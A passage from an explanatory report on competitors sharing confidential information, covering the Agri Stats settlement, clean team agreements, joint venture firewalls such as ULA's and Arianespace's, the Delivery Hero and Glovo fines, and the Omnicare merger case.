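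No new safety zone has replaced the old one. The agencies judge each exchange on its facts, and they later withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration too. The Justice Department set out its current thinking most fully in May 2026, when it explained its settlement with Agri Stats, which collects data from meat producers. In the court papers, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the department treats an exchange as riskier when the data are more sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable. Including reliability creates a slight problem for clean teams, since a buyer wants the most trustworthy data it can get.

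### Agri Stats

Agri Stats, founded in 1985, masked much of its data, but its readers knew their industry well. According to the government's complaint, the company served nearly all the large American producers of chicken, pork and turkey. It took data directly from their accounting systems, audited it, sorted it into common categories and sold it back in "books" hundreds of pages long. These covered raising animals, the cost of slaughter and processing, sales, and profits. Producers had to contribute data to receive the books, which Agri Stats refused to sell to supermarkets and restaurants.

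One line of a weekly report covered marinated chicken drumsticks, chilled and packed in jumbo trays. It showed a producer its own sales and the industry's, from which the producer could work out that it had about 19% of the market. It also showed the producer's average price, the industry average and the price in the top quarter of the market. The producer's price ranked second lowest of eight, and the report stated how much revenue it was losing by charging less than average. Without identifying any competitor, a producer in this position could raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because almost every other seller already charged more.

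Some of the averages covered only two producers, and the sales reports gave each one everything it needed to calculate the other's price. Suppose one producer sells 40% of a product, at $1.44 a pound, and the average for both is $1.50. Its own sales contribute 0.40 × $1.44 = $0.576 to the average. The other producer's sales contribute the remaining $0.924, and dividing that by its 60% share gives a price of $1.54.

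Other reports listed each plant separately, with a line number in place of its name. The government alleges that producers could often identify the plants anyway. Agri Stats listed the participating companies and plants at the front of each report, and people in the industry could recognise a plant from an unusual feature. Many figures ran to four decimal places, which made them easy to trace. A manager at Tyson, one of the largest producers, testified that once he had identified a plant in one report, he could find the same number in the others. Several departments at Tyson took part in a "naming process" for pork plants. An employee of the turkey producer Butterball boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty".

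Staff at Agri Stats sometimes bypassed the masking. In 2016, an account manager answered a question from the meat company Cargill by emailing it a comparison of its ground turkey prices with other suppliers' at particular supermarket chains. For one product at one chain, she wrote that Cargill charged 24 cents more than the other supplier, so Cargill could work out that supplier's exact price from its own. A clean team could prevent most of these leaks with little effort by rounding its figures, leaving out the list of contributors and sending every follow-up question through counsel.

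Agri Stats and the government dispute how much harm the reports did. Agri Stats has called the government's claims baseless and believes its services lower prices, according to a Reuters report in The Cattle Site's *DOJ to settle Agri Stats case in meat price crackdown* (2026). The government's economist, Marc Rysman, found that producers were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low as to cut one that it showed to be high. He also estimated that, allowing for other causes, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after the company suspended its pork and turkey reports in 2019. But Agri Stats suspended the reports because of private antitrust suits, and producers facing such suits may also have become more careful about pricing.

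In July 2026, a federal judge in Illinois rejected similar claims by turkey buyers in private suits that the exchange of reports was itself unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026). He found no evidence that the producers had used the reports in the way the buyers described, and thought aggregated data from a third party was closer to the exchanges that courts have allowed. He let separate claims of a direct conspiracy to cut production proceed against three producers. In the government's own case in Minnesota, Judge John Tunheim had decided in February that "numerous fact issues remain" and that a trial should settle them, according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The rulings concern different evidence, but together they make it hard to predict how a court would treat a masked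 report.

The trial never took place. On 7 May 2026, the Justice Department and six states filed a proposed settlement, in which Agri Stats admits nothing. The company would have to stop producing its sales reports, rankings and lists of participants, and an outside monitor would check compliance. It could continue to report costs and production, mostly as averages. These limits would be looser than the old safety zone's in some ways and stricter in others.

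| | Health-care safety zone | Proposed Agri Stats judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors to each statistic | At least five | At least three |
| Largest contributor | 25% | 70% |
| Age of the data | More than three months | 45 days on average, 90 days for production decisions |
| Selling prices | Allowed | Banned, except in a subsidiary's broader reports |
| Who can obtain the results | Not specified | Mostly anyone in the US willing to pay |

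The limits on contributors apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment, and they still allow some inference about individual producers. If three producers have 70%, 20% and 10% of output, with unit costs of 100, 120 and 120, the weighted average cost is 106. If the producer with 20% knows the market shares, it can remove its own figure and find that the other two average 102.5, which is close to the largest producer's true cost of 100. The age limit has a similar weakness. Breeding chickens begin to lay about six months after a producer places them on a farm, so placement figures that are 90 days old still help predict future output. But readers would see only industry figures, and supermarkets could mostly buy them too.

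In a client alert on the settlement, Wilson Sonsini notes that the Justice Department borrowed the structure of the old safety zone, but warns companies not to assume that the safety zone is back. The new numbers apply only to Agri Stats. Other companies should expect the agencies to ask what a sophisticated reader could reconstruct from the data and how that reader would use the result.

The Justice Department expects the settlement to help lower food prices, while the campaign group Economic Liberties condemned it for dropping the case. On 18 May, the court ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms while the court considers them. The judgment was still a proposal in June, when the government opened 60 days of public comment, and it becomes final only if Judge Tunheim finds it in the public interest. In a separate case brought by consumers over chicken prices, a judge approved a settlement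 with Agri Stats on 1 September. Vickers (2026), in *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes*, reports that the consumers receive no money but the judge considered the company's promised changes valuable.

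## Writing the agreement, policing it and closing it down

Decisions about who joins a clean team, what it reads and what it reports become binding only when the two companies sign a clean team agreement. They usually do this some days or weeks after signing a general confidentiality agreement for the whole deal. The clean team agreement is short and mostly standard, so writing it is easier than getting busy people to follow it for months, or getting the data back if the deal fails.

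### What each clause prevents

A list of named members stops the buyer from deciding file by file who is on the team. Under the Intertek agreement, each listed employee also signs a one-page statement that they have read the contract and will disclose, copy or use the data only as it allows, so they can't easily plead ignorance later. The rule for outside advisers is looser. One e-mail can cover everyone at a firm, so a junior consultant may work under a contract he has never read.

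New members need the other side's consent, as under Intertek's 12-hour rule, so that the list doesn't grow unchecked. Lenders are easy to forget, but a bank considering financing the purchase will want to see the target's figures and may also lend to the target's other competitors. The Hargreaves Lansdown agreement lets lenders join the clean team only with the company's written approval.

The purpose clause covers misuse that involves no leak. Intertek's clause limits use of the data to "the Relevant Matters", which include valuing the company, negotiating, planning the integration and preparing merger filings. A team member who reads the target's freight contracts to estimate savings may not use those rates when the buyer next bargains with the same haulier, even if he tells nobody where the numbers came from.

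A purpose clause can also stop a buyer that has read the files from making a hostile bid (an offer that the target's board opposes). Under the New York City Bar Association's *Model Unilateral NDA* (2023), sellers can do this by adding the word "negotiated" to the description of the deal. Hargreaves Lansdown did something similar by defining the deal as one that its board "would be willing to recommend" to shareholders.

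Other clauses limit who may receive the data. In the Advanced Medical Solutions agreement, the main permitted recipients are the clean team and the regulators who must approve the deal. Sharing data with regulators could expose it to the buyer's executives, who normally read drafts of their own merger filing and join calls with officials. The agreement therefore requires the lawyers to black out restricted data in the drafts and make sure none comes up on the calls. If a court or stock exchange demands the data, the Intertek agreement requires the receiving party to warn the other side first, so it has time to object.

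The restrictions in Hargreaves Lansdown's agreement do not cover information that is already public, that the buyers already lawfully had, or that they develop independently. These exclusions protect a buyer from being sued over its own ideas, but they also make it easy for a dishonest buyer to claim that information it misused was exempt.

Reporting clauses stop team members from passing on findings informally. Intertek's agreement requires them to send draft reports to the receiving party's outside competition lawyers, who decide what to remove. The disclosing party therefore depends on lawyers paid by its competitor. Advanced Medical Solutions reduced this risk a little by having two named lawyers at the buyer's main law firm check all advice, and by barring any advice that would let the buyer "deduce or calculate" the restricted data. In the Hargreaves Lansdown agreement, a legal contact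 on each side also handles every request for information, which should keep an analyst from phoning the target's finance director directly.

The duration clause keeps these promises in force after talks end. Advanced Medical Solutions and Hargreaves Lansdown chose about two years, while the Intertek agreement has no expiry date. Some plans stay sensitive longer than two years, and once the contract lapses, the seller would have to rely mainly on trade secret law to protect them.

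Breaches are difficult to remedy because the damage is hard to prove. A target that loses a customer in March can rarely show that the cause was the buyer's reading of a contract in January. In both two-year agreements, the buyer accepts in advance that a breach could do irreparable harm. This makes it easier for the target to get an injunction, a court order that forbids the conduct, without first proving a loss. An injunction works well to prevent a disclosure, but it does much less once a sales director has read the price list. The Hargreaves Lansdown bidders are also responsible for breaches by their advisers and lenders.

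The clean team agreement also has to be consistent with the general confidentiality agreement. If the general agreement lets any employee working on the deal see the data and the clean team agreement allows only six people, the buyer could argue that the looser rule applies. Advanced Medical Solutions prevents this by giving the clean team agreement priority. The New York City Bar Association warns that a mismatch between two such agreements caused problems in a dispute between Martin Marietta and Vulcan, two American suppliers of construction stone.

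### Enforcing the rules from day to day

Kramer Levin warns that procedures companies routinely ignore will give them little protection. A court may forgive some lapses, as one did in *Omnicare*, but companies can't count on it. FTC staff wrote in 2018 that, in their recent experience, companies could avoid misuse by following their safeguards more consistently. This suggests that carelessness causes more trouble than bad drafting.

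Enforcement starts before the seller uploads anything. One person checks which tier each document belongs in, and a second looks for things a quick reading misses, such as hidden columns, old comments or a customer's name in a file title. Advanced Medical Solutions must send restricted data separately and mark it "outside counsel only", which makes it less likely that someone will forward a mixed bundle to the whole deal team.

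FTC staff suggest that sellers forbid people to download or e-mail confidential files from the data room. The rule is sensible, but an economist can't run a cost model on files she can only look at. The seller can either give her a workspace inside the clean room or let her firm keep copies in a folder that only team members can open. Keeping copies is more convenient, but the seller can't cut off access to them once they leave its system. For paper documents, an American Bar Association handbook cited by Kramer Levin recommends a secure room where readers sign in and out and can't copy or remove anything.

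Files also end up in the wrong place by accident. FTC staff advise the receiving party to check that employees haven't saved clean team files on drives that the rest of the company can open. IT staff can search for the seller's file names, the deal's code name and a few unusual figures from the data. They should also check who can open the clean team's folder, since a new folder may inherit the permissions of the folder that contains it.

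Every employee with access needs to understand the agreement, and training is most useful if it covers awkward moments. For example, a team member's boss might ask him in the lift whether the target is really as cheap as everyone thinks. Even a smile could give away the answer, so he needs a reply ready, such as that all questions go through the lawyers.

Regular audits catch some of the problems that training doesn't prevent. An auditor can compare the list of people who opened files with the list of approved members, close the accounts of those who have left and check that counsel approved every report before it went out. It helps to give this job to a specific person. Under the Advanced Medical Solutions agreement, each outside firm names a person responsible for compliance.

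Most of this depends on the access log, a record of which account opened which file and when. If one account opened 300 customer contracts on the night before talks ended, the log will show it. Logs can also help an innocent buyer, because a claim that the sales director used the price list is much weaker if his account never opened it. Lawyers at Robins Kaplan, writing in Bloomberg Law, advise companies to track who receives and opens each item and to record who may not be briefed on it.

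But a log records only what an account did. It doesn't show whether anyone read the file, photographed the screen or described the contents to a colleague, or what they remember.

Conversations can leave no record. In February 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the sports retailers JD Sports and Footasylum nearly £4.7 million for breaking an order to stay separate while it investigated their merger. Their chief executives had met twice in summer 2021 and discussed planned store closures, supplies from major brands and contract negotiations. The CMA learned of the first meeting only because a third party gave it a video of the two men in a car. The companies could produce no notes, agendas or e-mails, some phone records had been deleted, and neither man could recall crucial details.

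JD Sports accused the CMA of using inflammatory language and reaching misleading conclusions, according to Retail Week. The companies had broken a regulator's order, not a clean team agreement, but even a perfect data room log would not have revealed those meetings. More than half of the fine was for poor safeguards, which the CMA thought had made such exchanges almost inevitable.

### Responding to a breach

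Suppose a clean team analyst emails the wrong spreadsheet, sending the target's customer prices to nine people at the buyer, one of whom approves bids. The buyer's lawyers should immediately tell all nine not to open, forward or discuss the file, and pause any similar exchanges until they know what went wrong. FTC staff say they would insist on that pause anyway.

The lawyers then find out who saw the prices and what they did with them. Mail records show who received and forwarded the file, but only interviews can reveal who talked about it. The lawyers also have to check whether the business acted on the prices. If the bid approver opened the file on Monday and the buyer cut its price to one of the listed customers on Wednesday, they need to know why.

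They must also isolate the material, and IT staff can start while the interviews are under way. Deleting every copy is risky, because an investigator may later need to see exactly what leaked and may suspect a cover-up if the material is gone. Outside counsel can keep one sealed copy and have the others removed. The target may demand the return or destruction of documents sent by mistake, which the Advanced Medical Solutions agreement allows except where the law requires the buyer to keep them. They must also isolate the bid approver, who should probably stay away from bids for those customers until the prices are out of date.

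The buyer must usually tell the other company about a breach. The Intertek agreement requires prompt written notice and help in recovering the data, and Hargreaves Lansdown's requires people to report even attempted breaches to their side's legal contact. The Takeover Panel must also be told promptly if restricted data reach a bidder such as H.B. Fuller, or any of its advisers outside the clean team.

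Whether to tell a competition authority is often a harder decision. FTC staff advise counsel who find a problem during the merger waiting period to report it before the staff discover the documents. A report could delay the deal or lead to an investigation, and the injured company might use it in a lawsuit. But a company whose merger is under detailed review will probably have to hand over many of its e-mails anyway, and the breach will look worse if the company seems to have hidden it. The case for reporting is much weaker if nobody opened the file and no agency is reviewing the deal. Sometimes reporting is compulsory. The CMA's order required JD Sports and Footasylum to immediately report any possible sharing of sensitive information, and almost £2 million of their fine was for sharing such information and then failing to report it properly.

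### When the deal closes

The barrier normally lifts at closing, because the two businesses then have the same owner and no longer need to compete. The Hargreaves Lansdown agreement then allows the clean team to give the buyers its full, unmasked analyses. H.B. Fuller promised to keep restricted data from its own directors and employees until its offer became unconditional, meaning that all the offer's conditions had been met.

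Sometimes the companies must stay apart even after closing. JD Sports had already bought Footasylum when their chief executives met. British law lets companies complete a merger while the CMA is still investigating it, but the CMA can then order them to keep competing. The D.C. Circuit's *F. T. C. v. Exxon Corp* (1980) describes a similar US court order from 1979, which let Exxon buy Reliance Electric but required it to run one Reliance business, a maker of speed controls for electric motors, as a separate company. The FTC was still challenging the purchase and wanted to be able to make Exxon sell that business intact. A buyer under such an order still needs a firewall, and lifting the clean team's restrictions at closing would defeat the order's purpose.

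### When the deal collapses

If the deal fails, the team must return or destroy the data. The three published agreements differ in how much they require.

| | Intertek | Hargreaves Lansdown | Advanced Medical Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 working days | None stated | Set by the general confidentiality agreement |
| Analyses based on the data | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
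| Back-up copies | Exempt if automatic | No exemption stated | Exempt if only IT or compliance specialists can readily open them |
| Confirmation | On request, within 10 working days | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

(The general confidentiality agreements may fill some of these gaps.)

Destroying the analyses is at least as important as destroying the original files. One slide comparing the two companies' costs could be more useful to a competitor than the 200 invoices behind it, because the analysis is already done. FTC staff therefore recommend that bidders also destroy their own internal analyses of the confidential data. A buyer may resist, since its valuation model includes its own ideas and its board may want a record of why it walked away. Hargreaves Lansdown's wording is broad enough to cover documents that "reflect" the data, which could include even the masked reports that counsel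 approved for the board.

The seller has almost no way to check that any of this has happened. It can't search a competitor's computers, and if it could, it would see the competitor's secrets. Even an honest buyer will struggle to find every copy. Some will be in old e-mails or on a consultant's laptop, and some will be hard to recognize, such as a profit margin that an analyst typed into a spreadsheet with a different name. Companies also back up whole systems at once and can't easily remove a single file from a back-up, so if the buyer restores a system six months later, the deleted file may come back with it.

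The seller can ask each member to sign a certificate that they have searched for the data and destroyed them. This makes people look for the files, and a false certificate would be damaging in court, but it doesn't prove that the files are gone. The Robins Kaplan lawyers note that dealmakers often give this last step low priority, which can be expensive. In *Tech Pharmacy v. Alixa*, a jury awarded $15 million after finding that the defendants had misused confidential information retained from due diligence. Interest and legal fees raised the total to $24 million.

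A seller can make the problem much smaller by keeping its files in its own data room from the start. It can then close every account on the day talks end and has to worry only about notes, photographs and analyses.

### What members remember

None of these measures can make a person forget what they have read. In the Exxon case, the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that barred Exxon's lawyers, both in-house and at outside firms, from also acting for the business that Exxon had to keep separate. The court observed how hard it is for people to suppress "information once learned", however good their intentions. That observation raises doubts about clean teams, which often treat outside lawyers as the safest readers. The Hargreaves Lansdown agreement, for example, allows outside advisers and the buyers' own lawyers to keep advising on other matters as long as they don't use the data, which relies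 on the kind of mental separation that the court doubted.

Within a few weeks, an analyst on the clean team will probably have forgotten the prices of 300 products, but she may remember for years that the target loses money in Germany or that its largest customer is unhappy. Those are the facts a competitor would most like to know, and she could act on them without realizing it. Cool-off periods help mainly by giving the information time to go out of date. Kramer Levin suggests briefing operational staff orally, which leaves fewer papers to recover but also little record of what the staff learned.

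What people remember from the data can also cause trouble for an honest buyer. Suppose a company looks at a competitor's new product, drops the deal and launches something similar two years later. It may have had the idea first, but it will struggle to prove that nobody was influenced by what they read. The Robins Kaplan lawyers suggest stating in the confidentiality agreement that both companies do their own research and may go on using it. They also advise the buyer to make sure it can prove that its product developers had no access to the data. Sellers may not like the clause about independent research, since it could protect a buyer that did copy. A seller with one especially valuable secret may do better to keep it out of the clean room until closing, even if the buyer offers less.

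## Joint ventures and other lasting collaborations

A merger's clean team breaks up once the deal closes or collapses. But some rivals cooperate for years without merging, often through a joint venture, a business they own together. They may share a factory or a rocket while competing in everything else. The risk has no closing date because the partners can keep learning new secrets. A price list from a failed merger may be out of date within a year, but a director on a venture's board may see a new one every quarter.

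A joint venture's staff and directors are also harder to separate from its parent companies. An engineer may come from one parent, spend six years at the venture and hope to return for a promotion. A director appointed by a parent often works full-time for that parent and owes duties to both companies. If the venture decides to offer a better deal to the parent's largest customer, the director's duty to the venture is to keep quiet, but the parent would expect a warning.

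### Keeping a venture apart from its parents

The basic safeguard is to give the venture its own staff, offices and computer network. If it borrows a parent's sales team, that parent has access to the venture's secrets. But full separation uses up some of the savings the venture was meant to produce, so many ventures buy services such as payroll and IT from a parent. The parent's staff who provide these services then need limits on what data they can access.

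The parents' directors need enough information to supervise the venture, but rarely all of it. For example, ASL, a joint venture between Airbus and Safran, wanted control of Arianespace, a company that launches satellites. Airbus also builds satellites, and Arianespace knew the designs and launch dates of the satellites it launched for Airbus's rivals. The European Commission approved the purchase on conditions in *Case M.7724* (2016). Under the published commitments, ASL's board does not see launch contracts that meet the financial targets in Arianespace's business plan. If a contract misses the targets, the board can use its margin, payment schedule and default risk to decide whether to stop it, but may not see the price, the customer or the launch period.

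Another safeguard is recusal, where a director leaves the room for a sensitive item. *Commission cartel decision delivers important takeaway* (2025), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, recommends it when a board has to discuss pricing intentions or future strategy. Recusal is easy to arrange, but it achieves little if the director has already read the papers or if the title of an agenda item, such as "Entry into Portugal", reveals the plan. In a venture with two equal owners, it can also leave one owner's directors to decide alone. It probably works best when the board has some independent members and someone filters the papers before they go out.

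Waiting periods serve the same purpose as a clean team's cool-off periods. Arianespace employees who handle confidential information may not join Airbus's satellite business until a set time after they leave. The Commission has kept the length of that period confidential. Airbus staff who negotiate with other launch companies face the same restriction on joining Arianespace. According to SpaceNews, these limits also make employees less likely to compromise their judgement in the hope of a later job at the other company.

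A joint venture sometimes needs confidential figures from each parent company. Suppose two carmakers share a battery plant, and its managers need to know how many batteries to make next year. Each carmaker's forecast of its battery needs would reveal how many electric cars it plans to build. An independent accountant could collect both forecasts and give the plant's managers only the total. The carmakers should not see the total, because each could subtract its own forecast to find the other's.

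Some information is simpler to share with everyone at once. ASL promised not to give Airbus its plans for the Ariane rocket before other satellite makers had them, and to keep holding meetings where all of them hear the same details. This removes Airbus's advantage without anyone having to keep a secret, but it only works for information the venture is willing to give all its customers.

### The firewall around United Launch Alliance

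One of the best-documented firewalls (rules and access controls that keep information from some people within an organisation) protected satellite makers that used United Launch Alliance (ULA). Boeing and Lockheed Martin, the only two companies launching medium and heavy satellites for the US government, announced this joint venture in 2005 to combine their rocket businesses. According to the FTC, the Defense Department concluded that the benefit of more reliable access to space outweighed the lost competition. The FTC therefore let the two companies stop competing on launches and tried to limit the side effects.

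Boeing and Lockheed still competed with each other and with Northrop Grumman to build satellites. To launch a satellite with their joint venture, ULA, Northrop would have to share technical details that either parent could use against it in the next bid. Boeing might also buy a launch from one of ULA's competitors, learn about its rocket, and pass that information to ULA. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2007) prohibited both kinds of disclosure unless the information's owner agreed in writing. The protection applied only to information the owner had marked as proprietary, and it lasted seven years from disclosure.

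The order made exceptions for people who needed a satellite maker's data to do their jobs.

| Who | What they could see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ULA team working on a satellite maker's bid | That company's data | No sharing with ULA teams working for other bidders |
| ULA directors from Boeing or Lockheed | Data for overseeing ULA | No management role in the parent's satellite business |
| Parents' finance and tax staff | Data they needed for accounts and tax returns and could not get otherwise | No management role in the parent's satellite business |
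| Parents' engineers helping ULA | Data they needed to give technical help | Access only while helping |
| Parents' support staff | Data they needed to provide services to ULA | Confidentiality terms in the service contracts |
| Other staff at the parents | Nothing without the owner's consent | |

Anyone at Boeing or Lockheed who received such data could not work on their company's bid for the same programme until at least a year after they last had access. The directors, finance staff and engineers also signed a written promise and had to return documents after using them. A ULA employee who moved to a parent company could start at once, but for a year could not work on programmes in which they had been substantially involved.

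The exception for engineers was the weakest part. Unlike directors and finance staff, engineers could hold management jobs in the satellite business, presumably because few other people could solve the technical problems. Clean teams face the same difficulty when the best judge of a technology also works on a competing one. The bar on bidding helped, but it covered only the programme in question, so an engineer who had learned Northrop's general approach to design could use it in a bid for a different satellite.

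ULA had three months to move into separately secured premises and give its staff different badges. It had two years to set up separate computer networks, and until those were in place it had to rely on procedures to keep the parents' staff out of its files.

The Secretary of Defense appointed a Compliance Officer to check all this. The officer had to be a government employee, and the companies could not object to the choice. The officer could interview anyone on three days' notice, inspect documents, computer systems and buildings, and order an immediate remedy for a leak. The companies also paid for outside help. The Department of Defense's *U.S. Air Force Reminder Re* (2015), a public notice, named Lieutenant General Ellen Pawlikowski as the officer and told interested companies how to contact her. Ordinary clean team agreements provide no such officer for a worried seller to contact.

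Each of the three companies had to send the officer a sworn description, at least once a year, of what it had done to comply. The officer reported annually to the Secretary of the Air Force, the Defense Department's general counsel and the FTC. The order did not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether data leaked or how often the officer stepped in.

Northrop worried that the draft order's exceptions for support staff left its data exposed. It dropped its objection after Boeing, Lockheed and ULA clarified that the confidentiality terms in their service contracts also covered other companies' information, according to the FTC's reply of May 2007. Eleven years later, Northrop bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK under an FTC order. The Department of Defense's *Notice to Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* records that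 this order also has a government compliance officer. Boeing asked how much of rivals' data a group of senior Northrop managers could see, according to the FTC (2018). Companies whose data are at risk have a strong motive to look for gaps in the rules, so it makes sense to show them a draft.

Arianespace's monitor is a private trustee rather than a government officer. The companies propose and pay the trustee, whom the Commission must approve. The trustee reports to the Commission every six months for the first two years and then annually, and consults the European Space Agency on technical questions. A trustee who depends on the companies for fees may hesitate to annoy them. The American officer did not depend on the companies for fees, but the Defense Department was ULA's main customer and had supported the venture, so it had reasons to avoid disruption.

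The two firewalls also differ in how long they last. The ULA order ended on 1 May 2017, after ten years, although Boeing and Lockheed still owned the venture. The Arianespace commitments run for 25 years, provided Airbus keeps building satellites as a main contractor. The limits on hiring run for 15 years.

Some critics doubt that firewalls work when one owner profits from both sides. In 2019, the FTC let the owner of Staples, an office supplies retailer, buy Essendant, a wholesaler that supplied many of Staples' smaller rivals. The FTC restricted those rivals' data to Staples employees doing wholesale work. The campaign group Americans for Financial Reform replied in *AFR Comment on FTC Staples Agreement* (2019) that the firewall was highly unlikely to be effective, noting that legal staff, shared services and a management oversight group would also have access. The ULA firewall's terms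 look stronger because it came with an inspector, while the Staples order only allowed the FTC to appoint one.

### Delivery Hero and Glovo

A company can also get a rival's secrets by buying a small stake in it. On 2 June 2025, the European Commission fined the German food delivery company Delivery Hero €223,285,000 and its Spanish competitor Glovo €105,732,000, according to its press release, *EU fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million*. Both fines include a 10% reduction because the companies settled.

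The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (2025) describes how collusion between Delivery Hero and Glovo grew after Delivery Hero bought its first stake in Glovo, of about 15%, in July 2018. The shareholders' agreement included promises not to hire each other's managers. In September the companies began to exchange sensitive information, including current prices, future pricing intentions, capacity, strategy, sales forecasts and costs. In October they agreed not to approach any of each other's employees except delivery riders. From January 2020 they also divided up markets. They stayed out of each other's countries, coordinated entry into new ones, and bought and sold businesses to remove existing overlaps. The collusion continued until Delivery Hero took control of Glovo in July 2022.

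Delivery Hero's stake in Glovo gave it the right to appoint one, and later two, of Glovo's directors. According to Mayer Brown, Delivery Hero's managers routinely received documents from board meetings and accounts of the discussions. Employees of the two companies also exchanged information directly, so better control of board papers alone would not have stopped the exchange. Wolters Kluwer's *Minority Stakes as a Conduit for Cartelization, and No Poach to Boot* explains that Delivery Hero also used, or threatened to use, the right to approve certain decisions that came with its stake to persuade Glovo to share markets. Much of the early evidence of market sharing came from WhatsApp messages.

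The Commission accepted that owning part of a competitor is legal, and that an investor may protect its investment. But it thought Delivery Hero's directors on Glovo's board could have protected the investment without passing sensitive information to Delivery Hero's staff. CMS's *The Food Delivery Services Case* quotes the Commission as adding that the directors' duty to act in Glovo's interests did not excuse the exchange. The Commission also expected antitrust safeguards for any direct contact while the companies prepared to combine in 2022.

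In effect, the Commission wants such a director to behave like a clean team member, who reads the papers and votes but does not report the details back. This is hard for an executive who runs a competing business and would be easier for an outsider or a retired manager. Wolters Kluwer advises investors to choose directors whose other work creates less risk. It also suggests putting rules on board information and recusal in the shareholders' agreement from the start.

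The decision leaves some doubt about where lawful supervision ends. Mayer Brown notes that settled cases include less reasoning than contested ones, and that the Commission could probably have punished this conduct even without the shareholding. The law firm worries that investors will now avoid asking proper questions. It also points out that a company that wants to work closely with a rival may be legally safer buying control than buying 15%. Even so, the Commission treated the exchange of information as a restriction of competition by object in its own right, so an investor that receives a rival's future prices can't assume it is safe just because it hasn't agreed to divide markets.

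Two months later, the Commission had the owner of another minority stake sell most of it. The investment group Naspers held shares in Delivery Hero and wanted to buy Just Eat, a competitor of Delivery Hero. To win approval, Naspers offered to cut its holding in Delivery Hero to a very low percentage within 12 months, according to Euronews (2025). A sale is harsher than a firewall, but it avoids 25 years of monitoring who reads the board papers.

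### Guidance in Europe and the United States

European companies have fairly detailed guidance on lasting cooperation in the Commission's Horizontal Guidelines, which explain how it applies Article 101 to agreements between competitors. The current version appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 21 July 2023 and replaced one from 2011, according to European Sources Online. Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements* notes that the chapter on information exchange recommends clean teams and independent trustees for any kind of cooperation, not just mergers. This could include a joint factory or a joint bid. When companies pool data, each should see only its own information and the final, aggregated information of the others, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The exchange should also go no further than its purpose requires.

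Under the guidelines, as long as parents have decisive influence over a venture, the Commission will generally not apply Article 101 to dealings between them and the venture that concern the venture's own markets. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* concludes that parents can freely share sensitive information with the venture about its activities. The two carmakers could therefore discuss battery costs with their jointly controlled plant, but could not use the same meeting to compare car prices. Delivery Hero could not rely on this rule because it did not control Glovo before 2022.

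American companies have had less guidance since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 collaboration guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Those guidelines explained how the agencies assessed joint ventures and information sharing, and included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The agencies' main reasons for the withdrawal were that the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis, as quoted in Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*.

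The agencies opened their inquiry into replacement guidelines on 23 February 2026, under new leadership. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the withdrawal of the old guidelines had been made "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had left millions of businesses without guidance. The FTC asked whether companies need guidance on data sharing, algorithmic pricing, joint licensing and cooperation over labour, and said new guidance would build on the old text. The agencies had released no draft when they opened the inquiry, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. Until new guidelines appear, companies planning a venture in the United States must rely on the statutes, court decisions and orders such as the one for ULA, though such orders bind only the companies they name.

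## What courts and regulators have accepted and punished

Courts have rarely ruled on how much merging competitors may tell each other, because most cases end in settlements. The main exception is *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth*, a suit over the merger of two American health insurers. It produced the first federal appeals court ruling on information exchanges before a merger, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pre-Transaction Information Exchange* (2011). The insurers had a clean team and won, although some of the information apparently reached people outside the permitted group.

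### Two insurers and one pharmacy

In 2005, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare were each preparing to sell drug plans under Medicare Part D, a new government-subsidised programme for older and disabled Americans. To win federal approval, an insurer had to show that it had enough pharmacies to serve its members, including those in nursing homes. Both insurers therefore negotiated that summer with Omnicare, the largest pharmacy company serving nursing homes, while also negotiating a merger with each other.

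Insurers paid pharmacies the average wholesale price, an industry benchmark, minus a percentage, plus a fee for each prescription. UnitedHealth agreed to a 12% discount, while PacifiCare expected to get 16%, according to the appeal judge in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (Tinder, 2011). For a drug with a wholesale price of $100, Omnicare would receive $88 from UnitedHealth and $84 from PacifiCare, before the fee.

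| Date | The merger | Contracts with Omnicare |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | The insurers discuss their drug plans | Both insurers are negotiating |
| 6 July | They sign the merger agreement | |
| 14 July | | PacifiCare breaks off its talks |
| 29 July | | UnitedHealth's agent signs at 12% off |
| 6 December | | Omnicare signs PacifiCare's standard contract at 16% off |
| 20 December | The merger closes | |
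| February 2006 | | UnitedHealth announces that it will use PacifiCare's contract |

Omnicare concluded that the insurers had planned this together and sued under section 1 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that PacifiCare had agreed to bargain hard while UnitedHealth waited to switch to the cheaper contract. Omnicare had seen part of the danger in October 2005, when it asked UnitedHealth whether PacifiCare would join UnitedHealth's contract after the merger. UnitedHealth replied that PacifiCare would follow its own strategy through 2006. Omnicare never asked whether UnitedHealth might join PacifiCare's contract.

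### What the insurers told each other

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the trial judge, Pallmeyer (2009), describes two confidentiality agreements. The first let only UnitedHealth's due diligence team see confidential information. The second put highly confidential material in a clean room that only a smaller clean team could enter. PacifiCare's outside antitrust lawyers, from Skadden, also reviewed all of PacifiCare's documents before deciding what UnitedHealth could see.

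UnitedHealth's head of corporate development testified that he wanted to be sure PacifiCare's drug plan would not lose a lot of money. He didn't need the nursing-home contracts for that, and his company's antitrust lawyer had said he couldn't see them. The lawyers sometimes advised the companies to share less than the other side requested, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Court Rules on Premerger Exchange of Information* (2011).

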